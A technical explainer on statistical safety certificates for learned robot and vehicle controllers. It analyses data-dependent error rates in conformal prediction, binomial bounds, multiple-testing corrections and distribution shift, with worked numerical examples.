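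Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a robot fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs takes 29,956 trials without a failure. The fastest automated setup that Gao and colleagues describe, a robot arm that resets its own scene, completes about 850 runs a day on a task with a drawer, so the trials would take about 35 days. An engineer who runs 50 trials by hand can show only, at the same confidence, that the robot fails in fewer than about 6 per cent of runs, and only if all 50 succeed.

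## Setting the error rate after seeing the data

In split conformal prediction, the engineer chooses the error rate α before running the controller. For several published certificates for learned controllers, the engineer instead runs the controller first, counts the unsafe runs, and then picks the α that matches the count. Coppola and Mazo argue that such certificates are invalid. The conformal theorem indeed does not support these certificates, but their stated bound on the unsafe probability is still correct, because an older and simpler argument gives the same number.

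### How the count becomes an error rate

After counting k unsafe rollouts among N, Lin and Bansal set

α = (k + 1)/(N + 1)

This choice of α makes l equal to k + 1, so the threshold is the (k + 1)-th worst score. The k unsafe runs have the k worst scores, so the threshold is also the worst score of any safe run. In the three-car test, α is 732/3,684,119, or about 0.0002, and the threshold is the score of the run that came closest to a collision without having one. The binomial sum then gives ε for the chosen β. Tayal and colleagues use the same α in the proof of their safety theorem.

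The method is convenient because the threshold always lies on the safe side, so almost any controller gets a certificate. But α then depends on the test results, although the user was supposed to set it. A controller that failed in 60 of 100 runs would get α = 61/101 and, at β = 0.05, a bound of about 0.68 on its violation probability.

Lin and Bansal also state that the safe share of the candidate set follows a beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. This cannot be literally true, because the set is fixed and its safe share does not change from draw to draw. The beta distribution applies when the threshold varies with the sample and α is fixed. A distribution for the safe share of a fixed set would require a prior. The prior that gives this beta distribution is proportional to 1/(1 − V), which heavily favours controllers that almost always fail.

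### The objection of Coppola and Mazo

Coppola and Mazo begin with the conditions of Vovk's theorem on sample-conditional guarantees. The user must choose α and ε before seeing the samples, so α cannot depend on how many of them turn out to be unsafe. The theorem then gives the confidence.

Even with α fixed properly, the theorem promises only a prediction set that should contain the next outcome with probability at least 1 − ε, not an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe run. If each run is scored only as safe or unsafe, the prediction set can be "safe" or "safe or unsafe". The second is always right but uninformative, and the theorem still counts it as a success. According to Coppola and Mazo, the promised confidence can therefore come from predictions that include every outcome, and it gives no information about V.

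Their example has only two samples. Take any α from 2/3 up to 1, so that l = 2 and the threshold is the better of the two scores. The sum has two terms, and the chance of a false bound is

(1 − ε)² + 2ε(1 − ε) = 1 − ε²

so the confidence is ε². With ε = 0.5, the theorem promises that, in at least 25 per cent of draws, the prediction set contains the next outcome with probability at least 0.5. Suppose that the controller is worse than that and fails with probability V = 0.6.

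| Unsafe runs among the two | Probability of this draw | Prediction for the next run | Chance that the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | safe | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.48 | safe | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.36 | safe or unsafe | 1 |

The prediction set reaches the required 0.5 only in the last row. That happens in 36 per cent of draws, which satisfies the theorem's guarantee of 25 per cent, but only because the predictions in that row exclude nothing. An engineer who sees one safe and one unsafe run might conclude that V is at most 0.5 with 25 per cent confidence. That conclusion is false because V is 0.6, and repeating the experiment does not change V.

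Coppola and Mazo checked this by simulation for 99 values of ε from 0.01 to 0.99, with V slightly above or slightly below ε. For each case they drew 50,000 pairs of calibration samples and 50,000 test points. The success rate was always at least ε². When V was above ε, every success came from a prediction set that included everything.

Coppola and Mazo apply the argument to three papers and call the reasoning in each incorrect. The papers are Lin and Bansal's, a later one that extends their method to black-box systems, and *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* by Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023). Dietrich and colleagues repeat the point about α, and the International Conference on Machine Learning lists Coppola and Mazo's note among its posters.

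### Does the example refute the bound?

Coppola and Mazo's definition of a valid confidence interval can settle this. A procedure that turns samples into an interval is valid at a given confidence level if, for every possible V, the interval contains V with at least that probability.

The engineer can turn the two-sample procedure into intervals by stating that V is at most 0.5 when the prediction is "safe", and at most 1 when the prediction includes everything. This statement is always true if V is 0.5 or less, and it is true in 36 per cent of draws if V is 0.6. For every V, it is true at least 25 per cent of the time, so the procedure passes the test.

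The example seems to show more than it does because it holds the interval from 0 to 0.5 fixed. A fixed interval either contains V or does not, with no probability involved. But the engineer's interval depends on the samples, and after two unsafe runs it extends from 0 to 1. With 25 per cent confidence, up to 75 per cent of the stated bounds may be false, and the bound stated after one safe and one unsafe run is one of those. Any confidence interval can be shown to fail in this way by picking a draw in which it fails.

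The uninformative case also arises outside conformal prediction. If every sampled run is unsafe, the best upper limit on V is 1. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Coppola and Mazo cite as valid, also gives 1 in that case. With β = 0.75 and one unsafe run out of two, its one-sided version gives 0.5, the same as above. With no unsafe runs out of two, it gives 0.134, which is much better than 0.5, because it uses the number of unsafe runs, which a fixed α ignores.

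### Proof that the number is a valid bound

The binomial upper bound can be derived without conformal prediction. The binomial sum from 0 to k, F(k, v), is the probability of at most k unsafe runs among N when the violation probability is v.

For any count k below N, the bound ε(k) solves F(k, ε(k)) = β. For k = N, the bound is 1. Lin and Bansal solve the same equation, with their l − 1 equal to k.

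F falls as v rises, so the bound is too low, with ε(k) < V, exactly when F(k, V) < β. If no count k satisfies this condition, the bound is never false. Otherwise, since F grows with k, the counts that give a false bound run from 0 up to some largest count m. The engineer fixed the candidate set before sampling, so the count follows the binomial distribution with N trials and probability V. The chance that it is m or lower is therefore F(m, V), which is below β by the choice of m.

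The proof uses no α, rank or threshold, and it treats k as random throughout. It does require the set and the controller to be fixed before sampling. If they are, the bound of 0.000265 for the three cars at β = 10⁻¹⁶ is valid, and so are the other bounds that Lin and Bansal calculate from a count.

Vincent and colleagues state the same bound directly for a count of failures and identify it as the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. They note that no method can improve on it without adding artificial randomness. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot, using 1,000 batches of 100 rollouts and a permitted error of 20 per cent. The bound was above the true failure probability at least as often as guaranteed.

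### What does not survive

The conformal derivation also supports a stronger claim, that a new run scores below the threshold with probability at most ε. It is stronger because the runs below the threshold include all unsafe runs and the safe runs that are closer to failure than any safe run in the sample. Choosing α from the count can make this claim false too often.

Two samples are again enough to show this. Let β = 0.05 and V = 0.5, with continuous scores. The bound is 0.776 if neither run is unsafe and 0.975 if one is.

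- With probability 0.25, both runs are safe. Their positions (the share of all runs that score worse) are then spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The threshold is the worse of the two, and its position exceeds 0.776 only if both do, which has probability 0.2. This contributes 5 per cent.
- With probability 0.5, exactly one run is safe. Its position exceeds 0.975 with probability 0.05, which contributes another 2.5 per cent.

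The claim about the threshold is therefore false in about 7.5 per cent of draws, above the stated limit of 5 per cent. If the engineer had fixed α at 1/3 or 2/3 beforehand, it would have been false in exactly 5 per cent of draws. The claim about V is never false in this example, because 0.5 is below both bounds.

So the count-based α is harmless if the engineer reports only how often the boat hits a boulder, but not if the engineer also reports that the boat keeps at least the threshold distance, say 0.003, from every boulder with probability 1 − ε.

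### Fixing α first

The conformal method can also certify safety without using the data to choose α. Before drawing any samples, the engineer chooses N, ε and β, finds the largest l for which the binomial sum up to l − 1 is at most β, and sets α = l/(N + 1). The engineer then draws the samples and looks at the l-th worst score. If this threshold is on the safe side, the engineer certifies that V is at most ε. Otherwise, there is no certificate.

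A certificate can be false only if V exceeds ε and the threshold is on the safe side. The probability beyond such a threshold is at least V, so it also exceeds ε. If α is fixed in advance, Vovk's theorem implies that the probability beyond the threshold exceeds ε in at most a fraction β of draws.

This answers the complaint about predictions that include everything. These come from samples whose threshold is on the unsafe side. The engineer issues nothing for such samples, so those predictions can no longer help the engineer keep a promise.

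Vincent and colleagues describe this test and prove that it accepts an unsafe controller with probability at most β. They also give the counting version, which compares the binomial upper bound with ε. The two tests always agree, because the l-th worst score is safe exactly when at most l − 1 runs are unsafe, and l was chosen so that the binomial bound is at most ε for exactly those counts. Coppola and Mazo say they have disproved Vincent and colleagues' claim that the conformal bound reduces to Clopper–Pearson when outcomes are binary, but the reduction does hold as a rule for accepting or rejecting a controller at a fixed ε.

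With 100 rollouts and ε = β = 0.05, the conformal and binomial tests both allow one unsafe run. The conformal test gives the bound V ≤ 0.05 whether the sample contains one unsafe run or none. The binomial bound improves to 0.030 at the same confidence if no run is unsafe. An engineer who wants only the unsafe probability therefore has no reason to use the threshold.

### A union bound over every possible count

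Dietrich and colleagues accept that α must not depend on the data, but they want a conformal guarantee that can still use the violation count. They make the guarantee hold for every possible count at once. With N samples, the count can take N + 1 values, from 0 to N. Each value gets its own α, fixed in advance, and a share β/(N + 1) of the permitted error β. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances, so all N + 1 statements are true together with probability at least 1 − β, including the one for the observed count.

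They compared this with the holdout method on the simulated oscillator from their other experiment, with β = 10⁻⁹, and averaged the results over 50 trials.

| Number of samples (N) | Holdout bound | Conformal bound with the correction | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.0226 | 0.0280 | 24% |
| 15,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0084 | 15% |

With 1,500 samples, each statement must hold with an error of at most 7 × 10⁻¹³. With 15,000 samples there are ten times as many statements, but the relative penalty is still smaller because the whole margin shrinks relative to the violation rate. The averages in the table correspond to a violation rate of roughly 0.35 per cent, or about five violations in 1,500 samples.

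The corrected conformal bound covers the set after the threshold has moved, whereas the holdout bound covers the set as it stood before the test. The claim about the moved set is the one that failed in 7.5 per cent of draws above. In this experiment the moved set had almost the same volume as the original (19.1 to 19.7 against 19.5), so the correction gave the engineer a guarantee on a nearly identical set. Dietrich and colleagues recommend the holdout method for tight bounds with few assumptions, and see conformal prediction as useful when the original set is poor and needs adjusting.

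### Does scenario optimization avoid the problem?

Lin and Bansal give a second proof of their safety theorem using scenario optimization. They discard all the unsafe samples, so the number discarded is the violation count, which means this proof also uses a number that depends on the data.

Under the discarding theorem of Campi and Garatti, the engineer can use any rule to choose which constraints to discard, including one that looks at all the samples, as long as the resulting solution violates the discarded constraints. But the theorem holds for a given N and k, so an engineer who wants to try several values of k has to apply it once for each and add up the β's.

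In their example, they fit a strip around a cubic curve so that it contains 2,000 data points, then discard 10, 20 and so on up to 90 points to make the strip narrower. The width falls from 6.08 with no discards to 2.06 with 90, while the bound on the probability that a new point falls outside rises from 0.017 to 0.097. Each of the ten bounds has β = 10⁻¹⁰, so the user can look at all ten, pick the preferred compromise and still have confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹.

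Dietrich and colleagues later used the same technique for conformal prediction, but applied it to all possible counts instead of ten. In the three-car test, the dispute changes little. Adding up β = 10⁻¹⁶ over all 3,684,119 possible counts shows that even the stronger claim about the threshold holds with an error probability of at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, without any change to ε.

A bound can depend on the data without such a sum if someone proves a theorem for that case. In *Wait and judge*, Campi and Garatti prove one for bounds that depend on the number of support constraints, the sampled constraints that determine the solution. The engineer solves the problem, counts the support constraints, and calculates the bound from the count. This bound is close to the one the engineer would have got by knowing the number in advance.

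### Trying many levels and keeping the best

The proof of the binomial upper bound requires the engineer to fix the set before sampling. Engineers often break this condition by testing one level, finding that too many runs fail, trying a stricter level, and reporting the first one that passes. Each bound on its own is false with probability at most β, but the probability that the reported bound is false can exceed β because the engineer had several chances to pass by luck.

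The effect is clearest when an engineer makes repeated attempts with separate samples. Suppose she trains ten controllers, each with V just above 0.05, tests each with its own 59 rollouts, and accepts any that never fails. Each controller has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 39 per cent. Vincent and colleagues therefore require a correction whenever someone compares several controllers' bounds to pick the best one, and point out that two earlier methods for choosing a low-risk controller omitted it.

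When levels are tested on the same samples, their results are strongly correlated, so the inflation is smaller. Suppose there are two levels and 93 rollouts, with ε = β = 0.05, and 59 of the 93 starting states also lie in the stricter set. The looser set passes with at most one unsafe run among 93, and the stricter set passes with none among 59. If V is just above 0.05 in both sets, at least one of them passes about 7.5 per cent of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for an engineer who extends a failed test from 59 to 93 rollouts.

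#### Fresh samples

The engineer can search for a level on one set of samples in any way, then draw a new set and test only the chosen level. The new samples played no part in the choice, so the proof applies with the full β. Of the three approaches below, only this one allows free experimentation, including retraining the controller on the results of earlier runs. The drawback is that it needs a second set of samples, which covers only one attempt.

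If the final test fails and the engineer tries again, each further attempt needs new samples and a share of β. The procedure in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* designs a sequence of control inputs and tests it on fresh simulated scenarios. If the test fails, the procedure adjusts a weight that trades performance against caution and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts fixed in advance. Each test uses β divided by that maximum. With β = 10⁻³ and at most ten attempts, each test would use 10⁻⁴, which raises the number of rollouts needed for a test without violations by a third.

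Because attempts are limited, the procedure aims for a violation rate somewhat below the highest that would pass, so that chance seldom rejects a good candidate. If no candidate has passed by the last few attempts, the procedure moves in equal steps towards the most cautious setting, reaching it on the final one. It may return the passing candidate with the best objective value, because β is divided among the attempts and the guarantee holds for every candidate that passes.

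#### A union bound over the levels

If the engineer writes down M levels before sampling, they can all share one sample set, with β/M for each. The starting states that fall inside a stricter set are independent draws from that set, so each level uses its own N and count. After seeing the results, the engineer may keep any level that passes.

For a test with no violations, the number of samples is proportional to ln(1/β). With 100 levels, β = 0.05 becomes 0.0005 and the test needs 2.5 times as many samples. If β is 10⁻¹⁰, it becomes 10⁻¹² and the test needs only 1.2 times as many. When there are many violations, keeping the same margin between the observed rate and ε takes about 4 times as many samples at β = 0.05 and about 1.2 times as many at β = 10⁻¹⁰. For the boat's test with 300,000 rollouts and ε = 0.001, the permitted number of unsafe runs drops from 271 to about 244 at β = 0.05 and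 from 196 to 186 at β = 10⁻¹⁰.

#### A fixed order

The engineer can avoid reducing β by testing the levels in an order chosen beforehand, from the strictest to the loosest, and stopping at the first failure. The certificate then applies to the last level that passed.

This works because a false certificate is possible only if the first level on the list whose true violation probability exceeds ε passes. All earlier levels are within the bound, so certifying any of them is correct, and the search can reach a later level only if this one passes. That happens with probability at most β, so the chance of a false certificate in the example with 93 rollouts is 4.8 per cent. Going from loose to strict and stopping at the first success gives the 7.5 per cent calculated above, because that search has several independent chances to end in a pass.

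The drawback is that one unlucky result at a strict level ends the search, even if looser levels would have passed. The strictest set must also contain enough samples to pass. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, that means at least 23,015 clean rollouts, so the list has to start at a level that keeps at least 8 per cent of the 300,000 samples.

| Approach | What the engineer fixes before sampling | β for each test | Samples for a clean test of 100 levels, relative to one level |
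|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | nothing for the search, one level for the final test | β | 2, if the search uses as many samples as the test |
| Union bound | the list of levels | β/100 | 2.5 at β = 0.05, 1.2 at β = 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Fixed order | the list and its order | β | 1 |

### The level search of Tayal and colleagues

Tayal and colleagues search M levels on one set of samples, and their printed algorithm meets none of these conditions. It draws no fresh samples for the level it returns, and it uses the full β at every level. It seems to move from the strict end towards level 0, as a fixed order requires, but it sets the strict end from the data, as the lowest learned value of any unsafe sample. The algorithm therefore starts where the sample is already known to contain almost no failures, and it places all the other levels relative to that point.

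With β = 10⁻¹⁰, the damage is small. Suppose that the engineer rounds each level to the learned value of one of the 300,000 sampled states. The search can then end at only 300,001 cuts, counting the whole set, however it uses the data. For each cut, the samples on the safe side are independent draws from the set that the cut defines. By the union bound, the chance of a false certificate is at most 300,001 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵. This is far above the stated 10⁻¹⁰ but still small. With β = 0.05, this argument would give no useful guarantee for the same search.

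The boat's certificate does not depend on the search. Its level was 0, which the method would have tested regardless of the data, so the chance that its bound is false is at most 10⁻¹⁰. The levels for the pursuing vehicle and the five robots came from the search.

The larger risk is that Tayal and colleagues divide the count at each level by all the samples. If a set contains 240,000 of 300,000 runs and 196 of those 240,000 are unsafe, calculating the bound with all 300,000 runs gives ε = 0.001, while the correct bound is 0.00125. Adjusting β cannot correct this error.

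The engineer can fix both problems by listing 100 levels before sampling, counting only the samples inside each set, and using β = 10⁻¹² for each. For a set that keeps all 300,000 samples, this lowers the number of permitted failures by only ten.

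## What the certificate assumes and leaves out

Even a correctly calculated bound holds only for the starting states, time horizon and system used in the sampling. If real use differs in any of these, the true failure rate can be many times the stated ε, and a smaller β does not prevent this.

### Where real runs start

V is an average over the distribution used to sample starting states. Suppose the engineer samples the boat's starts uniformly, and the only starts that fail are those in one small region, where all of them do. The region fills 0.05 per cent of the candidate set, so V is 0.0005, and a test with 300,000 rollouts produces about 150 failures. At β = 10⁻¹⁰ the engineer can certify ε = 0.001 with up to 196 failures, so the controller almost always passes, and the certificate is correct. But if the region is beside the jetty and 5 per cent of real trips begin there, 5 per cent of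 real trips hit a boulder, which is 50 times the certified rate.

A general bound follows from comparing the two distributions. Let w be the largest factor by which any region of starting states is likelier in use than in sampling. The unsafe states as a whole can then be at most w times likelier too, so

V in use ≤ w × V ≤ w × ε

In the pocket, w is 5/0.05 = 100, so the bound is 0.1. The actual rate is 0.05, half the bound, because V is half of ε. To guarantee a rate of at most 0.001 in use with w = 100, the engineer has to certify ε = 10⁻⁵, which takes about 2.3 million failure-free rollouts instead of 23,015. That larger test would contain more than 1,000 failures from the pocket, so the engineer would at least discover the problem. If real trips can begin in states that the sampling never covers, w is infinite and there is no bound.

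The simplest remedy is to draw the test's starting states from the deployment distribution. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this for a controller that hands over to a learned safety filter when its task becomes dangerous, and counts the runs that enter the failure set. The factor w is then 1, but the engineer has to know the deployment distribution and repeat the test when it changes.

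### When the controller changes the distribution

Some methods calibrate a margin on runs of one controller and then use the margin to build another. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this makes a safe system unsafe. A single state x starts between 0 and 1 and must stay at or above zero. In the learned model, a control u moves x at the rate u. In reality, x moves at the rate −(1 + x)u, so a positive control pushes it down.

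The calibration controller applies a constant negative control, say u = −1, which raises x, so every calibration run is safe. But the model's error is large, so the calibrated margin is about 6.2 over a horizon of one time unit with α = 0.1. A safety filter with this margin and a decay rate of 1 requires a control of at least 6.2 − x, because a strong positive control is safe in the model. In reality, that control drives every starting state below zero within about 0.12 time units.

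Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid this by changing the controller in steps, collecting new calibration runs under the current controller each time and limiting how much the model error can grow with each update. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its own filter. The guarantee covers the policy that collected the calibration data, but the robot later runs a different one. The rollout test in Lin and Bansal's procedure does not have this problem because the engineer runs the finished controller. The problem returns if someone retrains or adjusts that controller without repeating the test.

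### Many runs instead of one

The boat's certificate covers a single two-second trip. If V equals the certified 0.001, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 trips from fresh random starts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Those trips take only 33 minutes in total. To reduce the chance of any failure over those 1,000 trips to 1 per cent, the engineer needs ε of about 10⁻⁵ per trip.

One long voyage is harder to certify than many separate short trips, because each two-second stretch begins where the last one ended, after the current has carried the boat downstream. These starting points do not follow the sampling distribution, and some may lie outside the candidate set, so the certificate does not cover the second stretch.

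The simplest way to extend a one-step guarantee to several steps is to add up the failure probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) proves that if a one-step guarantee holds with error rate α at each step, the chance of at least one miss in k steps is at most kα, however the steps depend on each other. An invariant measure is a distribution that the system's motion leaves unchanged, so a state that follows it now also follows it later. Prediction errors also accumulate. If the system can magnify errors by a factor of 1.1 per step, a new error of 0.001 at each step can add up to 1.16 after 50 steps, compared with 0.05 without magnification.

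Adding up probabilities over time steps and constraints requires many samples. With 2,000 calibration samples, the smallest α that gives a finite threshold is 1/2,001. The Koopman filter's guarantee is therefore empty once the number of time steps multiplied by the number of constraints reaches 2,000. Covering 1,000 steps takes about 100,000 samples.

Blocks of steps reduce the waste. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, forecasts traffic conditions n steps ahead and bounds the total risk over T steps by

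⌈T/n⌉ × (α + nq)

where α is the chance that the forecast's uncertainty region misses the true conditions, and q is the chance at each step that the real clearance falls below the predicted margin. With n = 10, α = 0.001 and q = 0.0001, each block contributes 0.002, and 1,000 steps give a bound of 0.2. The bound still grows in proportion to time.

Scoring a whole run at once avoids summing over its steps. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) gives each rollout one score covering all its sampling times, so a single threshold holds at all of them, though only on average over rollouts. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) also considers a bound for the whole time series as more efficient than this sum. Lin and Bansal's score, the smallest distance to failure along the path, already covers the whole run within its horizon.

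The engineer could simulate whole voyages instead of single stretches. Certifying a bound of 0.01 on a voyage of 1,000 stretches at β = 10⁻¹⁰ takes 2,292 rollouts without a violation, or about 2.3 million simulated stretches. Certifying a single stretch at 10⁻⁵ takes about the same number. The long rollouts therefore take no more computation, and they require no assumption about where each stretch begins.

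A finite rollout can't cover unlimited time, so *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) adds a condition. It uses samples of the random disturbance to derive a bound for one step, then applies that bound repeatedly to limit the risk on the way to a target set. The added condition is that the target set is invariant, meaning that the system never leaves it after entering. If the boat's target is a mooring, the risk stops growing when the boat arrives, but only if the mooring holds.

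The confidence parameter β accumulates across certificates, separately from ε. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) issues a new risk certificate for each time window and splits β across the windows, as an engineer can across several levels. With 1,000 windows and a total β of 0.01, an equal split leaves 10⁻⁵ per window, and a test with no violations needs 2.5 times as many samples as it would at β = 0.01. All 1,000 bounds then hold together with at least 99% confidence, but the failures they allow still add up across windows.

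### The simulator and the limits of a tiny β

A certificate based on simulator rollouts applies only to the simulated boat. For example, the first boulder has a radius of 0.4, and the current directly upstream of it runs at 1.875. If the current were uniform, a boat with a top speed of 1 could just get round the boulder from 0.4 × 1.875 = 0.75 units upstream of its centre. If the real river runs 10 per cent faster, the boat would have to start about 0.83 units upstream. From any start directly upstream between these two distances, a perfect controller is safe in the simulator but hits the boulder in the river, and more rollouts in the same simulator would not reveal these collisions.

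Lowering β to a value such as 10⁻¹⁰ gains little if the simulator is much more likely than that to be wrong. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulator is wrong in a way that matters. The probability that the bound is false for the real boat is then at most the sum of the two chances, 0.01 + β. Lowering β from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹⁰ reduces this total from 0.011 to 0.010, but for ε = 0.001 it raises the minimum number of clean rollouts from 6,905 to 23,015. The 1 per cent is a judgement that samples cannot supply, but few engineers would put it anywhere near 10⁻¹⁰.

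The usual reply, which is sound, is that β was never meant to cover the model. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) uses 1 − β only to limit the chance of a "poor" training set, and notes that users often set β near 10⁻⁶. With a value that small, bad luck in sampling is no longer a concern, and any remaining doubt is about the model and the distribution. It also leaves room to split β across many levels or time windows. But 1 − β should not be read as confidence in the real boat. Runs of the real boat do not depend on the simulator, but usually only a few dozen are feasible, and they support only a loose bound.

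### Certificates that allow for a bounded shift

If the engineer can put an upper limit on how far real use differs from the sample, a larger ε can allow for the difference. The simplest measure is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. By this measure, the real starts in the pocket example differ from the sampled ones by at least 0.0495. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for optimization software, that a shift of at most ρ in total variation adds at most ρ to the permitted error in both the average and the sample-conditional guarantee. The argument also applies to controllers, because an unsafe run is an event too, so its probability can rise by at most ρ.

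Total variation treats a tiny displacement of every state as a complete change. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far, on average, one has to move the outcomes of one distribution to obtain the other. The 2025 risk analysis uses this distance for data from a simulator and use in the real world. If the distance is at most μ, then for any radius R the violation probability in use is at most

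ε_R + μ/R

with the same confidence 1 − β. Here ε_R is the bound that results when a sample counts as a violation if any outcome within R of it would be one.

Suppose the largest gap between the boat's real and simulated paths is 0.005 on average. At most 5 per cent of the paths can then differ by more than 0.1, since otherwise those paths alone would push the average above 0.005. Among the rest, a boat that keeps 0.1 clear of the boulders in the simulator also misses them in the river. The engineer therefore counts every rollout with a score below 0.1 as a violation and adds 0.05 to the resulting bound. A larger R shrinks the added term but requires more clearance, so more rollouts count as violations.

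*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* shows the effect of such counting in an example that fits a band around 500 noisy data points, with β = 10⁻⁴. For ordinary new points, seven samples determine the bound, which is 0.055. When the bound must also cover small displacements of the points, 24 samples count and it rises to 0.11. Fitting the band against displaced points from the start brings the count back to seven and the bound to 0.055, but makes the band 13 per cent wider.

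The next table shows how a shift changes N. It assumes that the engineer needs a violation probability of at most 0.05 in use, that β = 0.05, and that no rollout contains a violation.

| Permitted difference between sampling and use | Bound in use | ε to certify | Clean rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ε | 0.05 | 59 |
| Total variation of 0.01 | ε + 0.01 | 0.04 | 74 |
| Wasserstein distance of 0.001, with R = 0.05 | ε_R + 0.02 | 0.03 | 99, each with a clearance of at least 0.05 |
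| Total variation of 0.04 | ε + 0.04 | 0.01 | 299 |
| Starts up to five times likelier | 5ε | 0.01 | 299 |
| Total variation of 0.05 or more | at least 0.05 | none | no number suffices |

An added term is tolerable when the target is 5 per cent, but not when it is 10⁻⁴, the bound Lin and Bansal aim for, because a total variation of 0.0001 already equals the whole target. The factor w is more useful for rare failures because it multiplies ε.

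Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, apply the μ/R term to sets that should contain a system's future paths. They learned the sets from 1,000 simulated paths and tested them on 3,000 paths with slightly shifted starting points and about 5 per cent more spread. The share of paths that left the sets stayed below the bound for every shape they tried. Their limit on the distance between the distributions was 0.0243, so keeping the added term to 0.05 would need an R of about 0.49, which is large for a system whose starting region measures 1.2 by 0.9 in their other experiment. They warn that the term can grow considerably when the distributions differ more.

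Another approach compares the distributions of the scores instead of the states. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage by √(2LW), where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two score distributions and L is the maximum probability density of the calibration scores. With L = 2 and W = 0.0001, the loss is at most 0.02. Because of the square root, making W 100 times smaller makes the bound only 10 times smaller.

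Each of these bounds needs a quantity (w, ρ, μ or W) that the calibration sample does not contain. The user has to know μ in advance, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues make the same objection to earlier control methods based on a set of permitted distributions. An engineer who underestimates the shift gets a certificate that is no more valid than one that ignores it.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

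Adaptive conformal inference does without any limit on the shift. The controller makes a prediction at each time step, checks it one step later, and changes the error rate that sets its threshold:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction missed and 0 otherwise, α is the target and λ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, which makes the next prediction more cautious, and a success raises it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one prediction in ten misses. If αₜ falls below zero, the threshold becomes infinite and the next prediction cannot miss.

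This rule holds the share of misses near α for any sequence of data, even one that changes without warning. After T steps, the share differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ) / (Tλ)

where α₁ is the starting value. With the numbers above and α₁ = 0.1, the difference is at most 0.19 after 100 steps and 0.019 after 1,000. With α and α₁ both at 0.001, it takes about 21,000 steps for this term to shrink to the size of α itself.

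Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, compared an adaptive safety filter with an ordinary one on a simulated car that uses only images to reach goals among fixed hazards and movable cubes. Both filters check each action of the task controller against a learned value function and switch to a learned safe policy if the value is below a threshold. The ordinary filter keeps the threshold fixed, while the adaptive one raises it when recent predictions of safety have been too optimistic. Each filter was tested in 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

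| Controller | Unsafe steps per 1,000 | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task controller alone | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter with α = 0.1 cut unsafe steps to a seventh of those with the fixed threshold and reached about 30 per cent fewer goals. The guarantee explains only part of this. With α = 0.5, the guarantee would allow violations in half of the task controller's steps, far more than the 54 observed. The learned value function also determines which steps count as unsafe, so an error in that function affects the measurement too. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft because it limits only the long-run rate at which the filter's uncertainty estimate is wrong, and they do not certify the safe policy itself.

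The long-run average gives little information about any one run, whereas a sample-conditional certificate limits the failure probability of a new run. A car that violates its limit in 100 of 1,000 steps meets a target of 0.1 exactly, yet one collision may end the run. The rule also reacts only after a miss, but it still works when the certificate no longer applies because the river or the traffic has changed.

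The rule also makes the same correction after a near miss as after a crash. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, make the correction larger in proportion to the harm. On a simulated car that has to climb a hill, with α = 0.1 and 10,000 steps per run, violations fell from 5.98 per cent of steps under the standard rule to 1.53 per cent. The average cost of violations per step fell by about four fifths.

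*When World Models Lie* (2026) combines the online rule with a limit on the threshold that comes from whole calibration runs. If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, then with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of its steps whose error exceeds the threshold is at most the sum of α, a tolerance from the calibration and the term that shrinks with T. With α = 0.1, a tolerance of 0.05 and λ = 0.05, a run of 1,000 steps can still contain up to 169 such errors.

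## Ways to get a tighter bound from the same number of samples

Vincent and colleagues noted that once N independent rollouts from a fixed candidate set have produced k violations, the binomial upper bound cannot be improved without adding artificial randomness. Getting a tighter certificate from the same number of rollouts therefore requires certifying a better set, choosing the rollouts differently, or using information from outside the sample.

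### Retraining the value function on rollout results

A few bad errors in the learned value function can greatly shrink the certified set. Suppose the boat's network gives a value of 0.3 to a small pocket of starts just upstream of a boulder, and the controller fails from most of them. If those failures exceed what the target ε permits, the engineer has to raise the level above 0.3. That also removes every safe start anywhere on the river with a learned value between 0 and 0.3.

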